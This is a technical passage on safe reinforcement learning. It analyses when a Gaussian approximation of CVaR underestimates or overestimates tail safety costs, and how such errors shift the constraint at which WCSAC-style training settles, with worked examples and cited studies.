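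Long tails, like skewness, can make the Gaussian formula either too low or too high. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is symmetric but has much longer tails than the normal. Its standardised tail mean at α = 0.01 is 4.04, far above the Gaussian 2.67, so the formula underestimates the risk. At α = 0.1 it is 1.68, slightly below the Gaussian 1.755, so the formula slightly overestimates the risk. The extreme values raise the standard deviation, but they are so rare that they add less to the average of the worst tenth than the formula implies.

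*BCPPO* (2026), which proposes another tail-risk-aware method, lists among its limitations that a Gaussian approximation can miss "multimodal or heavy-tailed structure". This is correct, but missing that structure can lead the formula to either underestimate or overestimate risk. For example, the policy that costs 20 or 80 with equal probability has a cost distribution with two clear peaks, and the formula overestimates its CVaR by 28% at α = 0.1.

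### Rare accidents

A collision or a fall is often closer to an all-or-nothing event than to an exponential cost. Suppose that an episode costs M with probability p and nothing otherwise. The mean is pM and the standard deviation is M√(p(1 − p)). If p is at least α, every episode in the worst share is an accident, and the CVaR is M. If p is smaller, accidents make up only a fraction p/α of the worst share, and the CVaR is Mp/α. (This calculation needs the integral form of CVaR, since most outcomes are tied at 0.)

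With M = 100 and α = 0.1, the results are:

| Accident probability p | Skewness | True CVaR | Gaussian CVaR | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 31.6 | 1 | 5.6 | 5.6 times the true value |
| 1% | 9.8 | 10 | 18 | 85% high |
| 5% | 4.1 | 50 | 43 | 14% low |
| 10% | 2.7 | 100 | 63 | 37% low |
| 20% | 1.5 | 100 | 90 | 10% low |
| 30% | 0.9 | 100 | 110 | 10% high |
| 50% | 0 | 100 | 138 | 38% high |

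The formula is too low when p is between about 3.7% and 24.5%. For p up to 0.1, the true CVaR is 10pM, so the formula is too low if 9p > 1.755√(p(1 − p)), which gives the lower limit. For larger p, the true CVaR is M, so the formula is too low if 1 − p > 1.755√(p(1 − p)), which gives the upper limit. The underestimate is largest at p = α, where the distribution is the extreme case from the proof above.

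For this type of cost, the formula underestimates CVaR only when skewness is between about 1.2 and 4.9, and overestimates it outside that range. The overestimates for common accidents are easy to recognise because at p = 30% or 50%, the formula gives a CVaR above 100, the maximum possible cost of an episode.

The overestimate for rare accidents is less obvious, and it grows as the accident becomes rarer and worse while the mean stays at 10. The true CVaR at α = 0.1 remains 100, because the worst tenth of episodes always contains the entire cost, but the Gaussian estimate rises with the standard deviation. It is 63 if one episode in ten costs 100, 185 if one in a hundred costs 1,000, and 565 if one in a thousand costs 10,000.

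CVaR at α = 0.1 is the same for the first and third policies, and the formula gives the third a higher number only because it assumes a Gaussian shape. A safety engineer might still consider the third more dangerous and prefer the higher number. To make a one-in-a-thousand disaster dominate the measure, the designer has to choose a smaller α. This also changes which accidents the formula underestimates. At α = 0.05 it is too low for p between about 1.2% and 19%, and at α = 0.01 for p between about 0.07% and 12%. The largest underestimate, again at p = α, grows to 50% at α = 0.05 and 72% at α = 0.01. At α = 0.5, the formula is too low only for p between about 39% and 61%, and never by more than about 10%.

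The limit of 100 in this example holds for every non-negative cost with a mean of 10. The worst share α contributes α × CVaR to the mean and the other episodes contribute at least 0, so CVaR is at most μ/α. Keswani and colleagues use this fact to show how little a limit on expected cost guarantees about the tail. It also reveals when the Gaussian formula must be too high, which happens whenever μ + gσ exceeds μ/α. In terms of the ratio of standard deviation to mean, the condition is

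σ/μ > (1 − α)/(αg).

The right side is 1.25 at α = 0.5, 5.1 at α = 0.1, 9.2 at α = 0.05 and 37 at α = 0.01. If a Gaussian critic correctly predicts the mean and a standard deviation six times as large, it must overestimate CVaR at α = 0.1.

When a cost has no upper limit, its mean and standard deviation are never enough to prove that the Gaussian formula underestimates CVaR, although they can be enough to prove that it overestimates it. Whatever their values, nearly all of the variance might come from a single outcome so rare that it barely affects the average of the worst tenth of outcomes. The true CVaR would then lie just above the mean, below the formula's estimate.

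Even the true mean and CVaR together may not show whether the Gaussian formula reports too little risk or too much. Tetteh and Fleming measured an average cost of 20 and a worst-tenth average of 204 on a navigation task, and they report a ratio of 10.2. For non-negative costs the ratio cannot exceed 10, so the excess presumably comes from rounding the mean. Practically all of the cost therefore fell in the worst tenth of episodes, and the direction of the formula's error depends entirely on how the cost was spread within that tenth. If every episode in it cost 204, the formula with the correct variance would give about 128, which is 37% too low. If 3% of all episodes cost 680 and the rest cost nothing, the mean and CVaR would be the same, but the formula would give about 224, which is 10% too high.

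### What skewness changes

Skewness is a better guide when the cost distribution is already close to normal. In that case, a series expansion shows how a small amount of skewness changes the tail. Measure cost in standard deviations from the mean, and let s be the skewness. The Edgeworth expansion, a standard way of correcting the normal distribution for its higher moments, gives the probability of a cost below x as

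F(x) ≈ Φ(x) − (s/6)(x² − 1)φ(x).

Let z = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) be the normal quantile at which the worst share begins. With skewness, the probability below z is no longer 1 − α but differs from it by (s/6)(z² − 1)φ(z). Moving the threshold by a small distance δ changes the probability by about δφ(z), so a shift of δ = (s/6)(z² − 1) restores the balance. The corrected quantile is

z + (s/6)(z² − 1),

which is the first-order Cornish–Fisher approximation.

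CVaR is the average of these corrected quantiles over the worst share. That requires two integrals, both from z to infinity: the integral of xφ(x) is φ(z), and the integral of (x² − 1)φ(x) is zφ(z). Adding them with their weights and dividing by α gives

t ≈ [φ(z)/α] × (1 + z × s/6).

The factor in square brackets is the Gaussian multiplier, since φ(z) = φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) by symmetry. *On approximations of Value at Risk and Expected Shortfall involving kurtosis* (Barczy, Dudás and Gáll, 2018) gives the same formula, which comes from earlier actuarial work.

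The effect of skewness depends on z, which is 0 at α = 0.5, so a little skewness has no first-order effect on CVaR at that level. At smaller α, each unit of skewness raises the multiplier by z/6, which is 21% at α = 0.1, 27% at α = 0.05 and 39% at α = 0.01. The Gaussian multiplier also grows as α shrinks, so the added distance grows even faster, from 0.37 standard deviations at α = 0.1 to 1.03 at α = 0.01. For α above 0.5, z is negative, so positive skewness lowers the tail mean and the uncorrected formula is too high. Within this near-normal range, the popular reading of the figure is therefore correct only for α below 0.5.

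The exponential cost is a fairly demanding test because its skewness is 2. At α = 0.1, where the true CVaR is 3.30, the correction raises the estimate from 2.75 (17% too low) to 3.50 (6% too high). At α = 0.01, the corrected estimate is 5.73, which is 2% above the true value of 5.61. At α = 0.5, the correction is zero, so the estimate remains 6% too high.

That last error comes mostly from the fourth moment. Barczy and colleagues also give a version of the formula that includes excess kurtosis,

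k = E[(C − μ)⁴]/σ⁴ − 3,

which is 0 for the normal distribution and positive for most long-tailed ones. At α = 0.5, their formula multiplies the Gaussian multiplier by 1 − k/24 + s²/36. For the exponential cost, with k = 6, this factor is 0.861. It lowers the multiplier from 0.798 to 0.687, and the true value is 0.693. Positive excess kurtosis thus tends to make the Gaussian formula too high at α = 0.5, even for a symmetric distribution.

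These corrections are reliable only for moderate departures from the normal shape. Barczy and colleagues note that in general nobody has rigorously derived the error of the underlying approximation, and they cite an actuarial textbook's warning that it becomes unreliable once skewness exceeds 1 or at most 1.2. The result is sometimes still good beyond that range. For the 90/10 policy, which has a skewness of 2.7, the correction raises the estimated CVaR from 63 to 93, close to the true 100. But at α = 0.1 and a skewness above about 3.3, the corrected multiplier exceeds 3, the maximum possible for any distribution.

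For rare accidents, the skewness correction even raises the estimate when it should lower it. If one episode in a hundred has a cost of 100 and the rest have zero cost, the true CVaR at α = 0.1 is 10, but the Gaussian formula gives 18. The skewness is 9.8, so the correction roughly triples the multiplier on the standard deviation and raises the estimate to 55.

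## Which tasks produce skewed or long-tailed costs

The Gaussian formula works well when the cost-return is close to normal, so its accuracy depends on how a task generates costs. A cost-return is a sum over many steps, and such a sum tends to be nearly normal when each term is small compared with the total and terms far apart in time are almost unrelated. Safety costs often violate one or both conditions.

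### When many small costs add up to a normal distribution

According to the ordinary central limit theorem, a sum of independent terms with the same distribution and a finite variance approaches a normal distribution as the number of terms grows. A discounted sum needs its own version, because later terms shrink towards zero and adding more of them soon changes almost nothing. Gerber (1971), in *The Discounted Central Limit Theorem and its Berry-Esseen Analogue*, proved one for

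C = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …,

where the costs c₀, c₁, … are independent and have the same distribution. If the first three moments of a single cost are finite, the standardised sum approaches a normal distribution as γ approaches 1. Katriel (2018), in *A quantitative discounted central limit theorem using the Fourier metric*, gives a simple proof that needs only a finite variance.

The discount factor γ, rather than the number of steps, limits how close the discounted sum of costs comes to a normal distribution. If each step's cost has variance v, the sum has variance v/(1 − γ²). The first step contributes the largest share of that variance, 1 − γ², which is 2% at γ = 0.99. Every step's share approaches zero as γ approaches 1, but at a fixed γ the sum always stays some distance from normal.

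Gerber also bounded that distance. In Katriel's restatement, the probability that the standardised sum stays below a given value differs from the normal probability by at most

5.4 × E|c − m|³/v^(3/2) × √(1 − γ),

where m is the mean cost of a step. The middle factor is never below 1, so at γ = 0.99 the bound is at least 0.54. For a cost of 1 on 10% of steps it is about 1.5, which guarantees nothing, since two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. Even in the best case, guaranteeing a difference below 0.01 would take a discount factor above 0.999996. Convergence is much faster than this in practice, but the theorem alone is no reason to trust a Gaussian critic at γ = 0.99.

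Real costs are also not independent, because each state depends on the one before. *Approximations for the Distribution of Perpetuities with Small Discount Rates* (Blanchet and Glynn, 2018) does not assume independence. If the fluctuations of the running total of costs over long stretches approach Brownian motion (a continuous random walk with normal increments), the discounted sum is approximately normal when discounting is slow. *A Central Limit Theorem for Present Values of Discounted Cash Flows* covers payments that arrive at random times, which resemble a robot's occasional violations. *A central limit theorem for temporally non-homogenous Markov chains* (2015) covers total reward over a finite horizon. Its main conditions are that the variance of the total grows without limit and that a "coefficient of ergodicity" has a lower bound, which roughly means that the influence of past states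 keeps fading.

Byun and Perrault (2022), in *Normality-Guided Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, use a similar theorem to argue that returns are often approximately normal. They expect this in tasks with randomness and dense rewards (rewards on most steps). In several video games and simulated robot tasks, the quantiles their networks learned for a starting state were close to those of a normal distribution. However, this is evidence about learned predictions of reward, not about safety cost. A walking robot earns reward on almost every step, but its safety cost may be zero for hundreds of steps.

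### Rare violations

Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, describe the costs in navigation tasks as "sparsely activated" and argue that this makes learning the tail crucial. Sparse costs are far from normally distributed.

For independent costs, variances add up with weights γ²ᵏ and third central moments with weights γ³ᵏ, where k counts the steps. Summing both series gives

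skewness of the sum = skewness of one step × (1 − γ²)^(3/2) / (1 − γ³).

At γ = 0.99 the factor is 0.0945. For γ near 1 it is about 0.94√(1 − γ), so halving the skewness takes a discount horizon 1/(1 − γ) four times as long. A cost of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a skewness of (1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p)), which is large when p is small. The results for γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1 are:

| Steps with a violation | Mean cost-return | Skewness | True CVaR | Gaussian CVaR | Error of the formula |
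|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.25 | 13.9 | 13.7 | 1% low |
| 1% | 1 | 0.93 | 2.46 | 2.24 | 9% low |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 2.98 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 29% low |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 9.45 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 34% high |

(The true CVaR in the first row uses the skewness correction. The others treat violations as arriving at random moments in continuous time, which makes the distribution of the discounted sum easy to calculate.)

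When violations are rare, the skewness is roughly 0.94 divided by the square root of the mean cost-return, which is the expected discounted number of violations. With about ten expected violations, the Gaussian estimate of the CVaR is nearly exact at this risk level. With one, it is noticeably too low, and with 0.1, it is too low by over a quarter. At still lower rates it overestimates the CVaR, as it does for rare all-or-nothing accidents.

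A tight budget moves a policy towards the sparse end of this table. Li and colleagues allow a cost of 5 per 1,000-step episode in tasks with a speed limit, where each step above the limit costs 1. A policy that uses the whole budget violates the limit on 0.5% of steps, which gives a skewness of 1.3 even if the violations are independent. The budget of 25 that Tetteh and Fleming use corresponds to 2.5% of steps and a skewness of 0.58. The normal distribution therefore tends to fit best early in training, when the agent often violates the limit, and to fit worse as the policy becomes safer.

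Discounting also makes the critic's task harder, because episode costs can look fairly normal in a histogram when the cost-returns that the critic has to predict do not. If costs are independent across steps, their plain sum over 1,000 steps has 0.032 times the skewness of a single step's cost. The discounted sum at γ = 0.99 is three times as skewed as that, which matches a plain sum over 112 steps.

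### Costs that depend on each other

The violations so far have been independent, but a robot stuck against an obstacle may incur a cost on every step until it gets free. Suppose an incident starts on 1% of steps, independently, and adds a cost of 1 on each of ten consecutive steps. The average cost per step is 0.1, the same as for independent violations on 10% of steps. But each incident adds a total of 9.56, discounted to its first step, so the cost-return is 9.56 times the one in the table's 1% row. Its skewness is 0.93, compared with 0.25 for independent violations on 10% of steps, and the Gaussian formula is 9% too low instead of 1%.

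If one step in a thousand starts an incident of 100 costly steps, the average cost is again 0.1 per step, but the formula's estimate is 29% too low. A high average cost therefore doesn't show that the Gaussian fits. The Gaussian fits only when many separate incidents occur within the discount horizon.

When an episode can end early, its total cost depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a robot runs above its speed limit, at a cost of 1 per step, until it falls, and has a 1% chance of falling on each step. With no other time limit, the episode cost is the number of steps until the fall, which is nearly exponential with a mean of 100. The Gaussian formula is 17% too low at α = 0.1, as it is for any exponential cost.

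The same robot's discounted cost-return, by contrast, can't exceed 100 at γ = 0.99 and is spread almost evenly between 0 and 100. Its true CVaR is about 95, but the formula gives 101, which is 6% too high. A Gaussian critic trained on discounted costs would therefore slightly overestimate this robot's risk, although the same formula applied to its episode costs would underestimate it.

If a collision ends the episode and is the only source of cost, the episode cost is either zero or the cost of one collision, as with the rare accidents discussed earlier.

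Random layouts cause a different problem because they make some episodes harder throughout. Suppose that nine layouts in ten lead to violations on 1% of steps and the tenth leads to violations on 20%. Over 1,000 steps, the accumulated cost is about 10 in easy episodes and 200 in hard ones. If violations are independent, the cost within each group is nearly normal, with standard deviations of 3 and 13. But the mixture has a mean of 29 and a standard deviation of 57, so the Gaussian formula gives a CVaR of 129 at α = 0.1, while the true value is 200.

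Longer episodes would not make the total cost closer to Gaussian, because the gap between easy and hard layouts grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the random variation within each kind grows only with the square root of that number. The central limit theorems for Markov chains do not apply either, because they require the influence of the starting state to fade, and here the layout stays fixed for the whole episode.

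Hard layouts can also make the formula's estimate too high. If half of the layouts are hard, the mean cost is 105 and the standard deviation is 95, so the formula gives 272. The worst tenth of all episodes is then the worst fifth of the episodes with hard layouts, and their average cost is about 218.

A mixture of easy and hard layouts causes less trouble for the Gaussian approximation when the critic can distinguish them from the state. In the navigation tasks that Li and colleagues use, the state includes lidar readings of the surroundings. Once these show that a layout is hard, the critic can predict a high mean with a small variance, and the normal distribution may fit well. If the hazards are still out of range, the critic's prediction has to cover both easy and hard layouts. TRC is more affected by the mixture because it applies the Gaussian formula to a variance that includes the differences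 between starting states.

Measurements by Byun and Perrault suggest that such lasting differences between episodes are common. For four simulated robots, they recorded how much the remaining reward varied between episodes at several points during the episode. If rewards far apart in time were unrelated, the variance of the remaining reward would fall in proportion to the number of steps left, so with a fifth of the episode left, the standard deviation would be √0.2, or 45%, of its initial value. It was 47% for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, but only 20% for Hopper, 15% for Walker2d and 22% for Ant.

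Those three values are close to 20%, as expected if each episode had its own constant rate of reward. For these three robots, the standard deviation falls roughly linearly, whereas the central limit theorem, which Byun and Perrault say the decline supports, predicts a linear fall in the variance. Some episodes seem to go better than others throughout, or to last longer. If so, the shape of the return distribution depends on how those differences are distributed, and adding more steps will not make it normal. The data concern rewards, but a robot that moves differently from one episode to the next could easily show the same pattern in its costs.

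### Very large single costs

Benchmark costs are usually 0 or 1 per step, so a discounted cost-return at γ = 0.99 cannot exceed 100. More generally, Gerstenberg, Neininger and Spiegel (2022) note in *On solutions of the distributional Bellman equation* that if there are finitely many states and actions and the reward is a fixed function of them, the reward is bounded, and so is the return. The same holds for costs. The tails in these benchmarks are therefore bounded, though they can be long compared with the standard deviation.

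A cost measured in money or physical damage may have no practical upper limit, so one event can dominate the sum. Gerstenberg and colleagues name insurance and finance as fields where heavy-tailed rewards matter. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. If the variance is infinite, a Gaussian critic has no finite variance to learn. Blanchet and Glynn's theorem still allows a limit in some of these cases, but that limit is a stable distribution, and the normal is the only stable distribution with finite variance.

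The far tail can be heavy even when the variance is finite. Suppose that each step's cost exceeds x with probability x^(−2.5) for every x above 1. The variance is finite, so Katriel's version of the discounted central limit theorem holds, but Gerber's does not apply because the third moment is infinite. When the discounted sum is very far above its mean, the cause is mainly a single huge cost. For γ = 0.99 and large x, adding up the probabilities of such a cost at each step gives a probability of about 40x^(−2.5) that the sum exceeds its mean by x. The sum has a standard deviation of 10.6, so it lies ten standard deviations above its mean about once in 3,000 cases, which practically never happens with a normal distribution.

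Raising γ makes the centre of the distribution more normal, but the extreme tail keeps its power-law shape for every γ below 1. This matters little at α = 0.1, but a designer who chooses a very small α to guard against disasters is relying on the theorem in the extreme tail, where its approximation is worst.

### Measured episode costs

Tetteh and Fleming measured complete episodes in unusual detail. They trained five standard algorithms that limit the mean cost and tested the final policies on up to three navigation tasks. Every reset produced a new layout, and the agent always took its policy's average action instead of sampling one, so the layout was probably the main source of variation.

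In every reported combination of algorithm and task, the worst tenth of episodes had an average cost of 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget (110 to 455). The highest value comes from a single training run, while most of the others are averages over two to four runs.

Policies with similar mean costs had very different tails. On PointGoal1, where a simple robot has to reach goals among hazards, TRPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 47 and averaged 110 over its worst tenth of outcomes. PPO-Lagrangian had a mean of 55 but averaged 229 over its worst tenth. CPO met the budget with a mean of 19 and still averaged 139 over its worst tenth.

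Dividing the ratio of the worst-tenth average to the mean by ten gives the share of all cost that falls in the worst tenth of episodes. On PointGoal1, that share is 23% for TRPO-Lagrangian and 73% for CPO. A separate comparison on eight tasks covered SAC-Lagrangian, which limits the mean cost, and the paper's own OQ-SAC. On the four navigation tasks in that comparison, the ratios ranged from 4.0 to the 10.2 discussed earlier.

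A policy with a high ratio is not necessarily dangerous. On Hopper, OQ-SAC had a ratio of 10, but its worst-tenth average was only 1.0.

The distributions also differed in shape. In HalfCheetah, each step above a speed limit adds a cost of 1. For one SAC-Lagrangian policy on this task, the costs of 200 episodes formed two separate clusters, and 85 episodes exceeded 250. On PointButton1, another navigation task, the costs from a policy trained with the same algorithm were more spread out, and only 6 of 200 episodes exceeded 250.

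The Gaussian formula may not underestimate CVaR for the HalfCheetah costs, even though they look much less normal. If the 85 episodes were tightly clustered at one high cost and the other 115 near zero, the standardised tail mean at α = 0.1 would be 1.16. The Gaussian multiplier is 1.755, so the formula would overestimate CVaR by about 29%. This is because the high-cost cluster would contain nearly half of the episodes, so the worst tenth would cost about the same as the rest of that cluster.

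A policy trained on a version of PointGoal1 with two hazards shows the opposite case. It stayed within the budget in 94 of 100 episodes, but its worst ten had an average cost of 116. The six episodes over budget must have averaged between 177 and 194. If those six all cost the same and the other 94 cost nothing, the Gaussian formula would give 92, which is 21% below the actual 116. The policy also earned slightly negative reward, so its safe episodes were not the result of doing the task well.

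Tetteh and Fleming also tracked how cost built up over time in 40 episodes for one OQ-SAC policy per task. In the navigation episodes with the highest cost, violations accumulated over substantial parts of the episode. This is the pattern expected from a robot that gets stuck or faces a hard layout, rather than from independent violations scattered over many steps. In the locomotion tasks, costs stayed near zero.

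Calculating the Gaussian formula's error requires the standard deviation as well as the mean and CVaR. For TRPO-Lagrangian, with a mean of 47 and a CVaR of 110, the formula would be exact if the standard deviation were 36. Its estimate would be 24% too low if the standard deviation were 21, the lowest value compatible with that mean and CVaR, and 38% too high if it were 60.

The ± values in Tetteh and Fleming's results describe the spread between training runs, and the paper does not report the standard deviation across episodes. No other study cited here appears to give both a measured CVaR and the standard deviation for the same episodes, although anyone with the individual episode costs can calculate both.

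## How a low estimate becomes an unsafe policy

WCSAC trains the agent with the safety critic's CVaR estimate, so an estimate that is too low can affect the policy as well as mislead a reader. The algorithm updates the actor to reduce the estimate, and it raises or lowers the safety weight λ depending on whether the estimate exceeds the budget. When the estimate is too low, training can settle on a policy whose true CVaR exceeds the budget, and nothing else in the training loop corrects this.

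### The training loop

WCSAC uses each random batch from the replay buffer to update the reward critic, the safety critic's mean and variance, the actor and λ.

Write Γ(s, a) for the CVaR that the safety critic estimates for a state s and an action a. In the journal version of WCSAC, Yang and colleagues train the actor to minimise the batch average of

β log π(a|s) − Q_r(s, a) + λ Γ(s, a),

where Q_r is the reward critic's prediction. The first term favours random actions, which keep the agent exploring, and β sets how much that counts. Apart from this term, the actor maximises predicted reward minus λ times the estimated CVaR.

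The loss for the safety weight is the batch average of λ(d − Γ(s, a)). One step of gradient descent on it, with step size η, gives

λ ← λ + η (average Γ − d).

To keep λ positive, the code adjusts an unrestricted number and passes it through the softplus function.

Yang and colleagues usually give the safety weight λ a larger step size than the networks, because a slow weight takes too long to make the policy safer. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for safe autonomous driving, instead recommends that the policy adapt much faster than the weight. The choice affects how quickly and smoothly training settles, but either way λ stops moving only when the average Γ equals d.

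Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that cost estimates need to be more accurate than reward estimates. A reward critic with large errors can still improve the actor if it ranks the actions correctly. But the safety weight λ depends on the difference between the cost estimate and a fixed threshold, so even a small error near the threshold can move λ in the wrong direction.

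### Where training settles

Suppose that training converges and λ is still positive. Then the average estimate equals the budget. For a single cost distribution with the correct mean and standard deviation, the true CVaR is therefore

d + (true CVaR − estimated CVaR) = d + σ(t − g),

where t is the standardised tail mean and g the Gaussian multiplier. The violation is exactly the estimation error. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, describe such an offset as a shift in the effective threshold. A critic that is 10 too low turns a budget of 25 into one of 35.

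Consider an agent that chooses one speed v between 0 and 1 for a whole episode. Its reward is 100√v, so going faster always pays, though with diminishing returns. In one episode in ten it has an accident that costs 100v, and the other episodes cost nothing. This is the 90/10 policy scaled by the speed, so at α = 0.1 the true CVaR is 100v and the Gaussian estimate is 62.65v. With a budget of 25 and no discounting, the safety weight behaves as follows:

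| Speed | Reward | True CVaR | Gaussian estimate | Correct change in λ | Actual change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 45 | 20 | 12.5 | fall | fall |
| 0.25 | 50 | 25 | 15.7 | none | fall |
| 0.30 | 55 | 30 | 18.8 | rise | fall |
| 0.40 | 63 | 39.9 | 25 | rise | none |
| 0.60 | 77 | 60 | 37.6 | rise | rise |
| 1.00 | 100 | 100 | 62.7 | rise | rise |

The highest safe speed is 0.25, but training settles at 0.40, where the worst tenth of episodes have an average cost of 39.9. Between those two speeds, λ falls when it should rise. Even an agent that started at 0.25 would speed up, because its estimate of 15.7 is below the budget.

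The final value of λ doesn't show that the policy is unsafe. At a speed of 0.40, reward rises at a rate of 79 per unit of speed, and λ must be 1.26 for the penalty to balance it. With the true CVaR, λ would settle at 1.0. It is higher with the faulty critic because the estimate rises by only 62.65 per unit of speed instead of 100. A higher λ can compensate for this slower growth, but it can't change the speed at which the estimate crosses the budget.

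The Gaussian critic still does much better here than a limit on the mean. The mean cost is 10v, which is within the budget at every speed, so an agent with only a limit on mean cost would go at full speed and have a CVaR of 100.

This example is also the worst case for the Gaussian formula at α = 0.1, provided that costs are non-negative and the mean μ and standard deviation σ are right. The true CVaR can't exceed μ + σ√((1 − α)/α), and it can't exceed μ/α either. When the estimate μ + gσ is fixed at d, a larger σ raises the first limit and, by lowering μ, reduces the second. The highest possible CVaR is where the two limits meet:

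CVaR ≤ (d/α) / (1 + g√((1 − α)/α)).

This is 1.11 times the budget at α = 0.5, 1.60 times at α = 0.1, 2.0 times at α = 0.05 and 3.6 times at α = 0.01. So a designer who chooses a smaller α for extra safety also allows a larger relative violation.

The ceiling does not hold if the critic also underestimates the standard deviation, which the Wasserstein loss can cause. With the estimate of 27.5 calculated earlier for the 90/10 policy, the agent would settle at a speed of 0.91, where the true CVaR is 91.

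λ does not always stay positive. If the speed example had a top speed of 0.35, the estimate could never exceed 21.9. The weight would then sink towards zero and the actor would stop considering cost at all, although the true CVaR would be 35. The violation of 10 is smaller than the estimation error of 13.1 because part of the estimated budget remains unused. From the training curves, this would look like a task in which safety is easy. Yang and colleagues did see safety weights fall to small values in two tasks where the final policies broke the limit.

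Training often doesn't converge smoothly. Liu and colleagues describe how λ decreases once the policy looks safe, so the policy prioritizes reward again and crosses back over the boundary. If the cost estimate is too low, the policy oscillates around a boundary that is already unsafe. Liu and colleagues also suspect that critics become unreliable inside the safe set when most of their training data come from outside it. A Gaussian critic whose estimate is too low could make this worse by keeping the agent, and therefore its new data, outside the true safe set.

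More data would not move the boundary, because the error from the Gaussian shape remains even when the mean and variance are exact. By contrast, if the critic has the wrong mean for a risky action, an agent that keeps taking that action collects the data to correct it.

### Different tails with the same estimate

The agent in the speed example can only scale its risk up or down. Real agents can also choose between kinds of risk, and then the Gaussian formula can rank policies in the wrong order.

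Suppose two policies each have a CVaR limit of 25 at α = 0.1. The first has an accident with a cost of 39.9 in 10% of episodes and no cost in the others, so its mean cost is 3.99 and its standard deviation is 11.97. The second has an accident with a cost of 94.1 in 2% of episodes and no cost in the others, so its mean is 1.88 and its standard deviation is 13.17. The Gaussian formula gives a CVaR of 25 for both, so both appear to just meet the limit. Their true CVaRs are 39.9 and 18.8, so the first policy exceeds the limit and the second is within it.

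The two policies have the same penalty for every value of λ, so the algorithm chooses between them on reward alone. If the policy with frequent accidents earns 60 and the other earns 59, the algorithm chooses the first, which breaks the limit. The estimate can even rank the safer policy as riskier. If the 2% accident costs 100 instead of 94.1, that policy's true CVaR is 20, still within the budget, but its estimate rises to 26.6 and it fails the constraint.

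Adjusting λ can't fix this, because a higher λ scales the penalties for both kinds of accident by the same factor, and the error is in their ratio. Suppose two policies each have a true CVaR of 25, one through accidents costing 25 in 10% of episodes and the other through accidents costing 125 in 2%. Their estimated CVaRs are 15.7 and 33.2. At λ = 1.26, the actor would favor the policy with frequent accidents even if it earned up to 22 units less reward, although the two policies are equally risky by the measure the designer chose.

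### Optimisation seeks out low estimates

A risk estimate that is right on average over all policies may still be too low for the policy that training selects. Training pushes the actor toward actions with high reward and low estimated cost, and an action can have a low estimate because it is safe or because the critic underestimates its cost.

Finance has a similar problem. Agarwal (2004), in *Risks and Portfolio Decisions Involving Hedge Funds*, found that many equity-oriented hedge fund strategies have payoffs like those from selling put options on the market index, which earns a small premium in most periods and loses heavily in a crash. The usual mean–variance framework ignores this tail risk, and Agarwal used CVaR to show how much the framework underestimates it. Strategies with this type of risk are thus common among investments that people often judge by mean and variance, though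 the finding doesn't establish that fund managers choose them because standard risk measures miss the danger.

Random errors also make a policy look safer than it is, even when they average to zero. Suppose that ten actions offer the same reward and all have a true CVaR of 25, while the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5. The lowest of the ten estimates is then 17.3 on average. An actor that picks the action with the lowest estimate is no safer, but λ is updated as though the policy were well below the budget.

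Wu and colleagues make this argument for critics that estimate mean cost, and add that the bias can accumulate because a low prediction for one state becomes part of the training target for the state before it. To check, they trained SAC-Lagrangian, which corresponds to WCSAC at α = 1, on two tasks and compared its cost estimates with the average discounted cost of 100 test episodes. The estimates were far too low, and the policies satisfied the limit poorly. This comparison doesn't show how much of the error comes from minimisation and how much from other critic errors. None of it comes from the Gaussian shape, because the formula doesn't use the standard deviation at α = 1. For a smaller α, errors in the learned standard deviation add to the problem, and the formula multiplies them by 1.755 at α = 0.1.

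Quantile critics have the same weakness. Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn (2009), in *Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization*, found that portfolios chosen by minimising CVaR estimated from data are unreliable because optimisation magnifies the estimation errors, especially when tails are heavier. A more flexible model of the distribution removes the Gaussian's systematic error, but the remaining errors can still lead the optimiser to choose policies whose risk is underestimated.

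### Averaging over states

Even a perfect CVaR for every state and action would not guarantee a safe policy, because WCSAC adjusts the safety weight λ with an average of the critic's values over states from the replay buffer, while the designer usually cares about the costs of complete episodes. Tetteh and Fleming warn against treating three quantities as interchangeable: the critic's discounted CVaR from a given state and action, the signal that adjusts λ, and the CVaR of complete episode costs.

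Suppose 10% of layouts always lead to a cost of 100 and the rest to a cost of 0, and the critic can tell them apart. It then correctly estimates a CVaR of 100 in the hard layouts and 0 in the easy ones. If the buffer contains the layouts in the same proportions, these estimates average 10. But the worst tenth of episodes are those with hard layouts, so the CVaR over episodes at α = 0.1 is 100. Comparing the average with a budget of 25 therefore lowers λ when it should be raised.

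In this example, the averaging turns the limit on the tail back into a limit on the mean. Hard layouts could each have an accumulated cost of up to 250 before the average reached 25 and λ began to increase.

The average of the CVaRs for each starting state is never higher than the CVaR over all episodes. Taking the worst tenth of episodes from each starting state selects a tenth of all episodes, but the CVaR over all episodes uses the worst tenth overall, whose average cost is at least as high. The two measures are equal if all starting states are equally risky, and they can differ most if some are much more dangerous than others.

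A critic that recognises the layout can therefore make the signal for λ worse. While the hazards are out of sight, it gives both kinds of layout the same estimate, which is 63 with the Gaussian formula or 100 with accurate quantiles. Either would raise λ. Once the sensors reveal the layout, the average estimate drops to 10. TRC avoids this because it computes one variance over all episodes, so its estimate here would be 63.

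The formal definition of safety in both WCSAC papers is stricter than the training rule. It requires the estimated CVaR to stay within the budget at every step, so the policy would not qualify as safe in hard layouts. But training uses a single weight, λ, that responds to an average, so it can't enforce a separate limit for each state. The actor's loss contains λ times the estimate for each state, so the penalty is still larger in hard layouts, but it shrinks as λ falls.

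Averaging can also hide estimation errors. A Gaussian critic's estimates may be too high in some states and too low in others, so that the average is right and λ settles at a plausible value, but the actor still receives the wrong penalty in each of those states.

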